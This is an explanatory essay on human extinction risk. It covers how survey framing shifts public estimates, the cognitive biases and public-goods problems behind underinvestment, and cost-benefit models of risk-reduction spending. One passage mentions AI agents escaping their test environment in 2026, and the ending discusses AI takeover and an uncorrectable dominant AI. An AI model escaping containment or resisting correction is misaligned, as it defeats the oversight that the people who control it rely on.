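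The scale may be one reason. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so 2% can feel like the bottom of the range. People usually see odds used for rare events, such as winning a lottery. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might therefore answer 2% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds, and mean the same thing by both. Karger thought Lina Khan's 15%, which she offered as an optimist's figure, might be an example of this problem.

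The list of rare events could also have lowered the answers. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list in follow-up work, several people chose the lowest number that remained. The median answer of 1 in 15 million was also close to the odds of a newborn becoming president.

The organisers changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so their survey can't separate the two effects. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) helps to separate them. In three experiments, people gave very different estimates for unlikely hazards depending on whether the scale was "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and seeing the probabilities of other risks did not shrink that difference. Seeing those probabilities did make people less likely to grossly overestimate rare events, so both the scale and the examples probably affected the XPT's public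 survey. But it did not make people's estimates match their ratings of the same hazards on other scales any better, so a lower answer isn't necessarily closer to what someone believes.

Many people may have no settled belief to report. Few have had a reason to estimate the probability of human extinction, so they have to make up a number when surveyed. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, adds that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but overrate them once asked to think about them, which would mean that being surveyed changes their answers.

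Neither number is a reliable measure of public opinion. An estimate of 5% makes human extinction by 2100 about 15,000 times as likely as a given person dying from lightning. Many respondents abandoned their first answers after seeing comparisons like this, which suggests they had not meant them literally. But 1 in 15 million by 2100 amounts to one extinction every 1.2 billion years from all causes, including nuclear war. Few people who take nuclear war seriously as a threat to human survival would defend that figure.

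The public's estimate of AI's share of the risk changed much less. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for any cause when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. This is only one comparison, but people may have steadier opinions about which risks are larger than about how large each one is.

### Would the experts' answers change too?

The XPT's experts and superforecasters gave their estimates as percentages. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the other method on either group. It would probably affect them less, because many of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If the experts' median of 6% fell by a factor of 1,000, it would be about 1 in 17,000.

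Experts disagree about very small probabilities. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a factor of ten billion.

A commenter on Morris's post suggested that forecasters might also have been picturing a disaster that kills between 99% and 99.99% of humanity rather than extinction. That would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive, far above the XPT's limit of 5,000. The commenter expected lower estimates if the organisers asked separately about each stage between a catastrophe and extinction.

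Morris describes several ways to find out whether good forecasters can handle tiny probabilities. Researchers could check whether the forecasters' answers contradict one another, or score them in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. They could also ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number. Another reader proposed having people first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

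The results could matter for policy because some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a catastrophic risk of 0.000001% as a thousand times higher. The reader who proposed the two-step method doubted this because he thought people were much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse.

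### Polls on extinction

Many polls set no time limit, which produces much higher answers. When one survey asked for the chance of human extinction without giving a date, the median answer was 75%, according to 80,000 Hours. Humanity will presumably die out eventually, so that answer isn't alarmist. In a 2017 survey, the median American put the chance that climate change would cause human extinction at about 1 in 3. Greenberg got a similar answer when he repeated the question, but the median dropped to 1% when he asked about the next 50 years. Answers to questions without a date therefore can't be compared with expert estimates for 2100.

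In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how worried they were about nine possible causes of extinction. The results surprised 80,000 Hours, which had argued that people underrate the danger and which titled its article *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). But how worried people are doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, since someone can be very worried about a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone will die.

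YouGov's polling that year also found that about 70% of respondents thought nuclear war was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. 44% thought the same of AI, which ranked seventh of the nine threats, behind asteroids. These questions had no time limit, but when asked about the next 100 years, 34% thought extinction from any cause was at least somewhat likely. If "somewhat likely" means more than 50%, a third of Americans are far more pessimistic than Ord. But people may use the phrase for much smaller chances when the event is so terrible.

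People are even less likely to name AI when they have to think of the threats themselves. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100, without showing them a list. Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. A list can prompt people to choose a threat they have never considered, but in a 2023 survey that offered one, only 4% of Americans chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war. In the same survey, 66% said that extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely", and 46% said so for the next 50 years.

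These polls are better evidence of a disagreement about the ranking than about the total risk. Most experts who compare the risks put AI first, but the public usually puts nuclear war well ahead of it. The graduates in the XPT's survey put both at 2%, which was lower than the experts' estimate for AI but nearly four times their estimate for nuclear war. The public may rank AI higher now, because all these surveys took place before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in the summer of 2026.

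### Are Ord's figures a million times higher?

80,000 Hours says Ord's estimates are "about one million times higher than what people normally think". His total is 1 in 6 over 100 years. If the risk is constant over time, that equals 8.7% over 50 years, or 13% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, which are the periods the surveys use.

| Survey | Period | Public's median | Ord's total for that period | Ord's figure is higher by a factor of |
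|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, first survey | 50 years | 1 in 10 million | 8.7% | 870,000 |
| Greenberg, highest repeat | 50 years | 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 9 |
| XPT public, as "1 in X" | To 2100 | 1 in 15 million | 13% | 2 million |
| XPT public, as a percentage | To 2100 | 5% | 13% | 2.7 |

The claim is accurate for Greenberg's first survey and an understatement for the XPT's "1 in X" question, but it is wrong by a factor of more than 100,000 for the other two results. Using means instead of medians reverses the comparison, because the mean answer in each of Greenberg's surveys was higher than Ord's 8.7%. Ord's total also covers more than extinction, so the table somewhat exaggerates how much more pessimistic he is.

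The claim makes even less sense for individual risks. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets were a million times what people normally think, the public's estimate would be 1 in a trillion. But in YouGov's survey, more people thought an asteroid was likely to end the human race than thought AI was.

The notes to the 80,000 Hours article call the survey results "very unstable" and conclude only that a significant number of people, say over 25%, think extinction in the near future is extremely unlikely, and probably less likely than an asteroid strike. Greenberg's surveys support this more modest claim much better, since even in the one with the highest median, 39% of people put the chance below 1 in 10,000. But some of those people may have meant only that extinction won't happen, like the respondents in the XPT's follow-up who chose the lowest number on the list. Dividing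 Ord's estimate by such an answer is a misleading way to measure the public's mistake.

The notes rightly add that such unstable answers give no reason to be confident that humanity is handling these risks rationally. But having no settled estimate is a different problem from having one that is a million times too low.

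## Why might people and governments give these risks too little weight?

People can underrate a risk by thinking it less likely than it is, or by doing too little about it even when they judge its likelihood correctly. For example, a government that faces a 1% risk might believe it is 0.01%, or might accept the 1% figure but budget as if it were 0.01%. It would spend the same amount in both cases, but better forecasts would help only in the first.

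*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) collects psychological experiments that bear on both mistakes. Yudkowsky warns that any uncomfortable truth will seem to match some psychological error, so critics should show that a belief is false before explaining why people hold it. The experiments can therefore suggest why people might underrate the risk of extinction, but they can't show that people do.

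### Why a risk might seem smaller than it is

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than stomach cancer. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's mistakes closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

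People who live on flood plains seem to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they need to worry about, and many refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so the same habit could make one seem unlikely. Yudkowsky adds that dams can create a false sense of security. They make floods rarer, but people take fewer precautions, and each flood does so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises.

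In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) calls this problem the unavailability heuristic. Societies can learn from experience to avoid a "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery, but they can't learn from experience to prevent extinction. Wiener thinks this inability to learn is a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty about the risk.

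Morris describes a tendency to treat very small probabilities as zero. This can lead to either mistake, since someone may believe the probability is zero or may know it isn't and ignore it anyway. A 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein shows how badly people judge what is nearly impossible. Participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were wrong 10% of the time.

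Extinction could happen in many ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will occur. If seven independent disasters each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 52%. But listing possible disasters can also push estimates too high, as Sandberg and Bostrom warned about their 2008 survey.

Enthusiasm for a technology can make it seem safer. Finucane and colleagues found that people who heard that a technology such as nuclear power had larger benefits thought its risks were smaller, though the two had no logical connection. Yudkowsky admits that he once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology and didn't worry about it at all.

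### Why people might do too little about a risk they accept

People's concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims, a tendency called scope neglect. Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird and decide how much that image is worth to them.

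Limited budgets can explain why people didn't offer a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds, which would have meant $8,000, but not why they offered slightly less for 20,000 birds than for 2,000. Each group also saw only one number, so participants had nothing to compare it with. This insensitivity to numbers is weaker but still large for human lives. Carson and Mitchell found that when they described the risk from chlorinated drinking water as 600 times higher, people would pay only about four times as much to remove it. Wiener calls the same tendency "mass numbing". It could lead someone who knows exactly how likely extinction is to care little more about it than about a much smaller disaster.

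People also do less when others could act instead. In experiments by Latané and Darley, 75% of people alone in a room reported smoke coming in under a door. When three people were in the room, someone reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had acted as people do when alone, someone would have reported it 98% of the time. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the third person reported it only 10% of the time.

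The bystander effect could work in two ways. People may fail to act because they expect someone else to, or they may underestimate the danger because everyone else looks calm. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is doing more about existential risks may also be judging the danger by other people's reactions. But the effect may be much weaker for these risks than for smoke in a room, because people have years to study them rather than minutes to react, and governments can make officials explicitly responsible for them.

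### Is extinction much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors?

How much effort to put into preventing extinction depends partly on how bad people think it would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a larger difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and extinction. Their three scenarios were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

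Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100% of people dying.

They gave this task to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. They randomly assigned participants in each sample to different versions of the question. The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

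| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

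Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the future. The zebra and sterility versions support this because both make the immediate suffering less prominent. However, the effect of sterility was not quite statistically significant in the American sample. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

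But half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans were still unconvinced after a reminder about the future. Some may have considered the future and decided that the people alive now matter more. That is a moral disagreement with Parfit, and no experiment can show that they are wrong. Participants may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted. The version with a happy future persuaded more people, but it told them that humanity was certain to recover and that life would then be better "in every conceivable way".

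Few people are indifferent to extinction. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said it would be bad, and most felt strongly that humanity should prevent it.

### High estimates and low priority

People may not make preventing extinction a top priority even when they think it has a substantial chance of happening. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese people, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction this century were 5% and 15% respectively. The median answers for how high that chance would have to be to deserve the very highest priority were 30% and 40%.

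The priority Americans gave to reducing extinction risk depended on whether they had to weigh it against other problems. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 Americans ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

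Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of getting people to give preventing human extinction a higher priority. In the first, they asked some participants how high the risk of everyone in a city of one million dying would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked the same question about all of humanity. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for humanity from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not significantly change how people divided resources between preventing extinction and addressing problems such as healthcare.

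In the second, they spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the likelihood of an event by its consequences. The training didn't change people's priorities either, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among people who had the training and 12% among those who didn't.

These experiments suggest that higher probability estimates alone might not change what people want governments to do. But the surveys can't show that people's priorities are mistaken, because Coleman and colleagues didn't ask how much people thought extra money would achieve. Nearly everyone thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but someone who doubts that extra money would achieve much has a good reason to put healthcare first. The priorities were also unstable. People given neither the training nor the question about the city leaned slightly towards extinction prevention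 in one experiment and slightly towards the other problems in the next.

Participants may also have thought that governments were already doing a lot. Their median guess was that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks, which would be more than $2 trillion a year. They thought it should spend 11%.

### When fear makes people do too much

Vivid stories can make a disaster seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, though two events can't be more likely together than either is alone.

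Johnson and colleagues found a similar mistake in what people would pay for insurance. Business students about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for terrorism insurance on the whole trip, which included that flight.

Dread can also make people overreact to a small risk even when they know how small it is. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an experiment in which the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a frightening outcome and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance.

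Sunstein and Zeckhauser note in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the availability heuristic can lead people to take too many precautions when examples of a risk come to mind easily, and to ignore the risk when none do. This could help explain why the public ranks nuclear war well ahead of AI as a threat to humanity, since Hiroshima is so widely known. Because the effect can go either way, psychology doesn't give us a reason to raise every estimate of a rare disaster. A detailed story about how AI might kill everyone could lead some people to overrate that risk, while others ignore it because it has never happened.

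Fear of a particular scenario can also lead governments to misspend money. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the US government was guarding specific targets against film-like terrorist plots at the expense of emergency services that could help in any disaster. Wiener warns that a badly chosen precaution against one catastrophe could increase the risk of another.

### Who pays and who benefits

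Governments could do too little even if nobody made a psychological mistake. Preventing a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they help pay. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the United States, which it says has about 5% of the world's population and so would get only about 5% of the benefit of its spending on climate change.

Suppose a country with 5% of the world's population could spend $10 billion on a programme that prevents $100 billion of harm, spread evenly across everyone in the world. The world would gain a net $90 billion. But the country would receive only $5 billion of the benefit, so paying for the programme alone would leave it $5 billion worse off. It would gain only if the benefit to the world were more than 20 times the cost.

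Twenty such countries could share the cost, with each paying $0.5 billion and receiving $5 billion. But each would be tempted to let the others pay. If the harm prevented is proportional to spending, one country's $0.5 billion prevents $5 billion of harm worldwide, but only $0.25 billion of that is its own. It therefore saves $0.25 billion by not contributing, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if all 20 countries reason this way, each misses out on a net gain of $4.5 billion.

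If the argument is right, countries will do too little to prevent these risks, but they will still do something. Congress supported the American search for dangerous asteroids even though the whole world benefits, perhaps because the search was cheap. Countries can also sign treaties, but they need ways to detect and punish cheating.

Counting future people widens the gap between the benefit to one country and the total benefit. Suppose the same $10 billion programme also brought $900 billion of benefits to people not yet born. The total benefit would be $1 trillion, but the country's present citizens would still receive only $5 billion. If they considered only themselves, they would pay for the programme alone only if its total benefit were more than 200 times its cost. With Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, the country's 400 million present citizens would be fewer than one in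 a million of those who stood to gain.

Future people can't vote or pay today's governments to protect them. Voters can still act for them, and participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys gave the duty to protect future generations as one of the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad. However, elections reward quick results. If a government halves a risk of 0.1% a year and stays in office for five years, it has only about a 1 in 400 chance of preventing a disaster during that time. Voters would notice the cost, but if the government did prevent a disaster, they would see nothing happen.

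There is little direct evidence that elections lead governments to neglect these risks. 80,000 Hours reports that, according to people who have spoken to senior British officials, many of those officials want to reduce the risks but struggle to because of the news and the next election. It also says that most countries have no agency clearly responsible for these risks.

The law also gives companies and researchers too little reason to be careful, a problem Wiener calls underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit normally discourages dangerous behaviour, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

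### The test of Covid-19

Covid-19 was a chance to test the idea that people neglect pandemics because they can't remember one. Many biosecurity experts expected governments to overreact and then lose interest, a pattern they call the cycle of panic and neglect. Ord says their main plan was to use the panic to secure funding that covered many possible pandemics and that governments couldn't later move elsewhere. But in early 2024 he judged that there hadn't been a panic stage, and that spending on defences against future pandemics was "disappointingly weak" in Britain and worse in the United States.

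Ord's claim about how spending compared with what people expected is his own judgement, as he gives no budget figures. If he is right, lack of memory can't be the whole explanation. He thinks Covid made worldwide catastrophes much easier to imagine, yet governments did little to prepare for the next one.

Several of the other mechanisms could apply to Covid. Preparedness is still a public good with distant benefits. People may also treat Covid as the worst a pandemic can do, just as people on flood plains treat the last flood as the worst possible. Ord observes that countries and political parties united against the threat for only a few months before old divisions returned.

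Cost doesn't fully explain the inaction either. Restricting research that makes pathogens deadlier or more contagious would cost far less than building new defences. Ord was surprised that this research was continuing much as before, even though the pandemic might have started in a laboratory. He thinks political disputes and mistrust between the United States and China got in the way, but he had expected them to draw more attention to the question.

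### Where the money went

In 2017, 80,000 Hours compared how much people and governments spent each year on four of the main risks. For scale, the world spent about $1.3 trillion on luxury goods and $1.5 trillion on research and development.

The table also divides each amount separately by two later risk estimates, Ord's for existential catastrophe and the XPT superforecasters' for extinction. The spending covers one year and the estimates cover most of a century or more, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

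| Risk | Annual spending, 2017 | Per percentage point of risk, using Ord's estimate | Per percentage point of risk, using superforecasters' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | over $300 billion | over $3 trillion | – |
| Nuclear war | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | $14–135 billion |
| Extreme pandemics | $1 billion | $300 million | $100 billion |
| AI | $10 million | $1 million | $26 million |

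AI risk received by far the least money relative to its size on either estimate. Whether pandemics were more neglected than nuclear war depends on which estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is right. Climate spending looks enormous here because most of it aims to prevent harm far short of an existential catastrophe, so the table doesn't show that it was excessive.

The AI figure is the most outdated of these nine-year-old numbers. 80,000 Hours counted only about 20 people working full-time on AI safety research, but the leading AI companies now employ their own safety researchers. Private funding for nuclear arms reduction, by contrast, fell when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew.

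Any newer total would also depend on what it included. Training an AI system to follow instructions can make it safer, but also makes it easier to sell. Ordinary hospitals and vaccine factories would help in an extreme pandemic, even though nobody built them for that purpose.

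## How much is it worth spending to reduce them?

Low spending on a risk is a mistake only if more money would do enough good. That depends on how much each extra dollar would reduce the risk and how much that reduction is worth. The most cautious way to value the reduction is to count only people who are already alive.

### The cost of saving a life

80,000 Hours gives a rough example. Suppose spending $100 billion would cut the chance of extinction over the next century by one percentage point. With about ten billion people alive, that would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2017 that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a life for about $7,500. The $100 billion would match that cost per life even if it cut the risk by only 0.13 percentage points.

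Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated a far higher cost, averaging $9,200 per year of life, or about $300,000 per life. He started with 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, and a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over the century. He then assumed that spending $1 billion a year for the whole century, or $100 billion in total, would lower that risk from 1% to 0.99%.

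The two estimates therefore involve the same amount of money, but in Lewis's it reduces the risk by only a hundredth as much, which accounts for most of the 300-fold gap. The remaining factor of three comes from Lewis's smaller population and his use of ranges instead of single values. The ranges include cases in which money achieves little, and these raise the average cost.

80,000 Hours thinks Lewis is too conservative about both the size of the risk and what the next billion dollars could do. It would not be surprised if funding the most neglected work cost less than $100 per life saved. But tripling Lewis's risk estimate to 3% would lower his cost per life only to about $100,000, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the spending would reduce the risk, which neither side has measured.

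Even Lewis's figure is reasonable by the standards of rich countries. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence generally approves treatments that cost up to £20,000–30,000 for each year of healthy life they add.

### Would it pass a government's usual test?

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That amount is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million.

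In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below nine billion, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save an expected 181,500 lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each.

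Cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. Shulman and Thornley use the highest standard discount rate, 7% a year, and suppose that the government pays everything at the start but gets the whole benefit after ten years:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The programme passes the cost-benefit test even though the calculation counts only American lives. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so it would also pass if future generations were excluded. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

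On the cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk over the decade at 1.85%, mostly using Ord's estimates, so the programme would have to remove about a thirtieth of it. They also assume that any full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion people, which is plausible only if the highest estimates of soot and famine are right. The superforecasters in the XPT gave lower risks, which work out at about 1.2% per decade for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and 0.13% for extinction. The risk of five billion deaths should lie between those two figures, so the programme would have to remove between a twentieth and a half of it. A twentieth seems possible, but a half is a lot to expect from one country.

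The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the chance of one is about 1% a year, and lowering that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. They expect their measures to cost less than that and to reduce the risk by more.

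### A model of spending on AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a similar calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. But people can't simply hand over more than a year's income, and the money might not remove the risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model that accounts for both problems.

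In the model, people face a one-off risk of extinction from AI and choose how much consumption to give up beforehand to reduce it. In the main version, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of this risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. After allowing for the ten years, Jones values the rest of an average person's life at about 120 years of consumption. Eliminating all of the removable risk would therefore be worth 1% × ½ × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP.

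Spending nothing is best when, roughly:

(share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove) × (years available) × (value of lives at stake, in years of GDP) < 1

In the main version, the left side is ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

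| Change to the main version | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, which for the United States is over $2 trillion a year. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

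The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 could justify large spending or none, depending on when the risk occurs. If all of it came in the next ten years, the best amount to spend would be about 5% of GDP, using the main version of the model with 0.38% in place of 1%. If it were spread evenly to 2100, each decade would carry only about 0.05%, and the best amount for this decade would be zero. The model's figure for how much risk a year's GDP would remove is also not based on data, so the model is better evidence that large spending could be reasonable than that 8.1% is the right amount.

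### Adding future generations

None of these calculations depends on people who haven't been born yet. If we include Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, 80,000 Hours' one-percentage-point reduction would save five trillion expected lives, at two cents each. Even a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would save five million. This is why Bostrom thinks small reductions in existential risk can be worth more than almost anything else people could do for others.

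His argument is strongest on the total view, which holds that creating a person who lives 50 happy years is as good as adding 50 happy years to an existing life. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that fully acted on this reasoning would go much too far. It might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose only a very small risk. Voters would remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley therefore want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk almost as much. Citizens who care more about the distant future could still vote for more spending.

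### If the risk stays high

Sagan's figure also requires humanity to last ten million years, which is very unlikely if the risk stays high. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that a high risk can therefore weaken the case for reducing it. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and uses a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Suppose each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

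*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 1 in 6, this comes to only five centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for those that follow, which adds up to *v*/*r*. So the gain is:

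*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving the risk brings the same benefit whatever the starting risk. If the risk is 1 in 6, halving it raises the chance of survival by 1 in 12, and surviving is worth six centuries, so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it raises the chance of survival by only 1 in 100, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. That is still an enormous benefit, since *v* is the value of everyone's life over a hundred years, but it is far less than Sagan's figure suggests.

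Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, halving this century's 1 in 6 risk is worth three centuries at today's value. If the tenth is worth a hundred times the first, the same cut is worth 33 centuries. If value doesn't grow, even halving the risk in every century from now on is worth only six. In all these versions, the same proportional cut would be more valuable if the starting risk were lower.

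The result changes a lot if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 1 in 12, so it is worth 10,000 ÷ 12, or about 833 centuries. The table shows how this value depends on the length of the dangerous period and the risk afterwards.

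| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 8.3 centuries | 83 | 833 |
| 2 centuries | 7.0 | 70 | 695 |
| 5 centuries | 4.3 | 40 | 402 |
| 10 centuries | 2.0 | 17 | 162 |
| 20 centuries | 0.7 | 3.1 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the current risk is high, reducing it has vast value only if the danger will soon pass and the risk will then stay very low. If that high risk lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety, so halving the risk in one century hardly helps.

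### Will the danger pass?

Most people who think existential risk is high blame technologies that make it easier to cause destruction. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how humanity will control those technologies.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would help. For example, a country with 5% of the world's population that began to care equally about everyone would have 20 times as much reason to prevent a global disaster. But cutting the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 means reducing it by a factor of more than 1,600.

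Thorstad thinks Leopold Aschenbrenner has made the best argument that the period of danger is temporary. The argument is economic: as people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to buying another television, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can drive the risk towards zero. Some economists think pollution follows a similar path, rising as countries industrialise and falling once they are rich. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas engineered pathogens and AI become more dangerous as technology advances, and those advances also contribute to safety research. Societies in the model also divide their money in the best possible way, while in practice each country has a reason to let others pay for safety.

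Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, since even light would take years to travel between them, but people are unlikely to build any for many centuries.

Thorstad's paper leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to him, says that humanity may face the danger of superintelligent AI's arrival only once. A nuclear war could happen in any year as long as the weapons exist, but people who safely made the transition to superintelligence might not have to make it again.

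That would not be enough on its own. Even excluding AI, Ord's estimates add up to a risk of about 9% a century. If the risk stayed at 9% after this century, halving the current 1 in 6 would be worth only about one century. The gain would be much larger only if the risks from engineered pandemics and the other dangers fell too. The essay suggests a benign AI with a permanent advantage over all its rivals might suppress them. But nobody could correct such an AI if it turned out not to be benign, so creating it would be one of the biggest risks.

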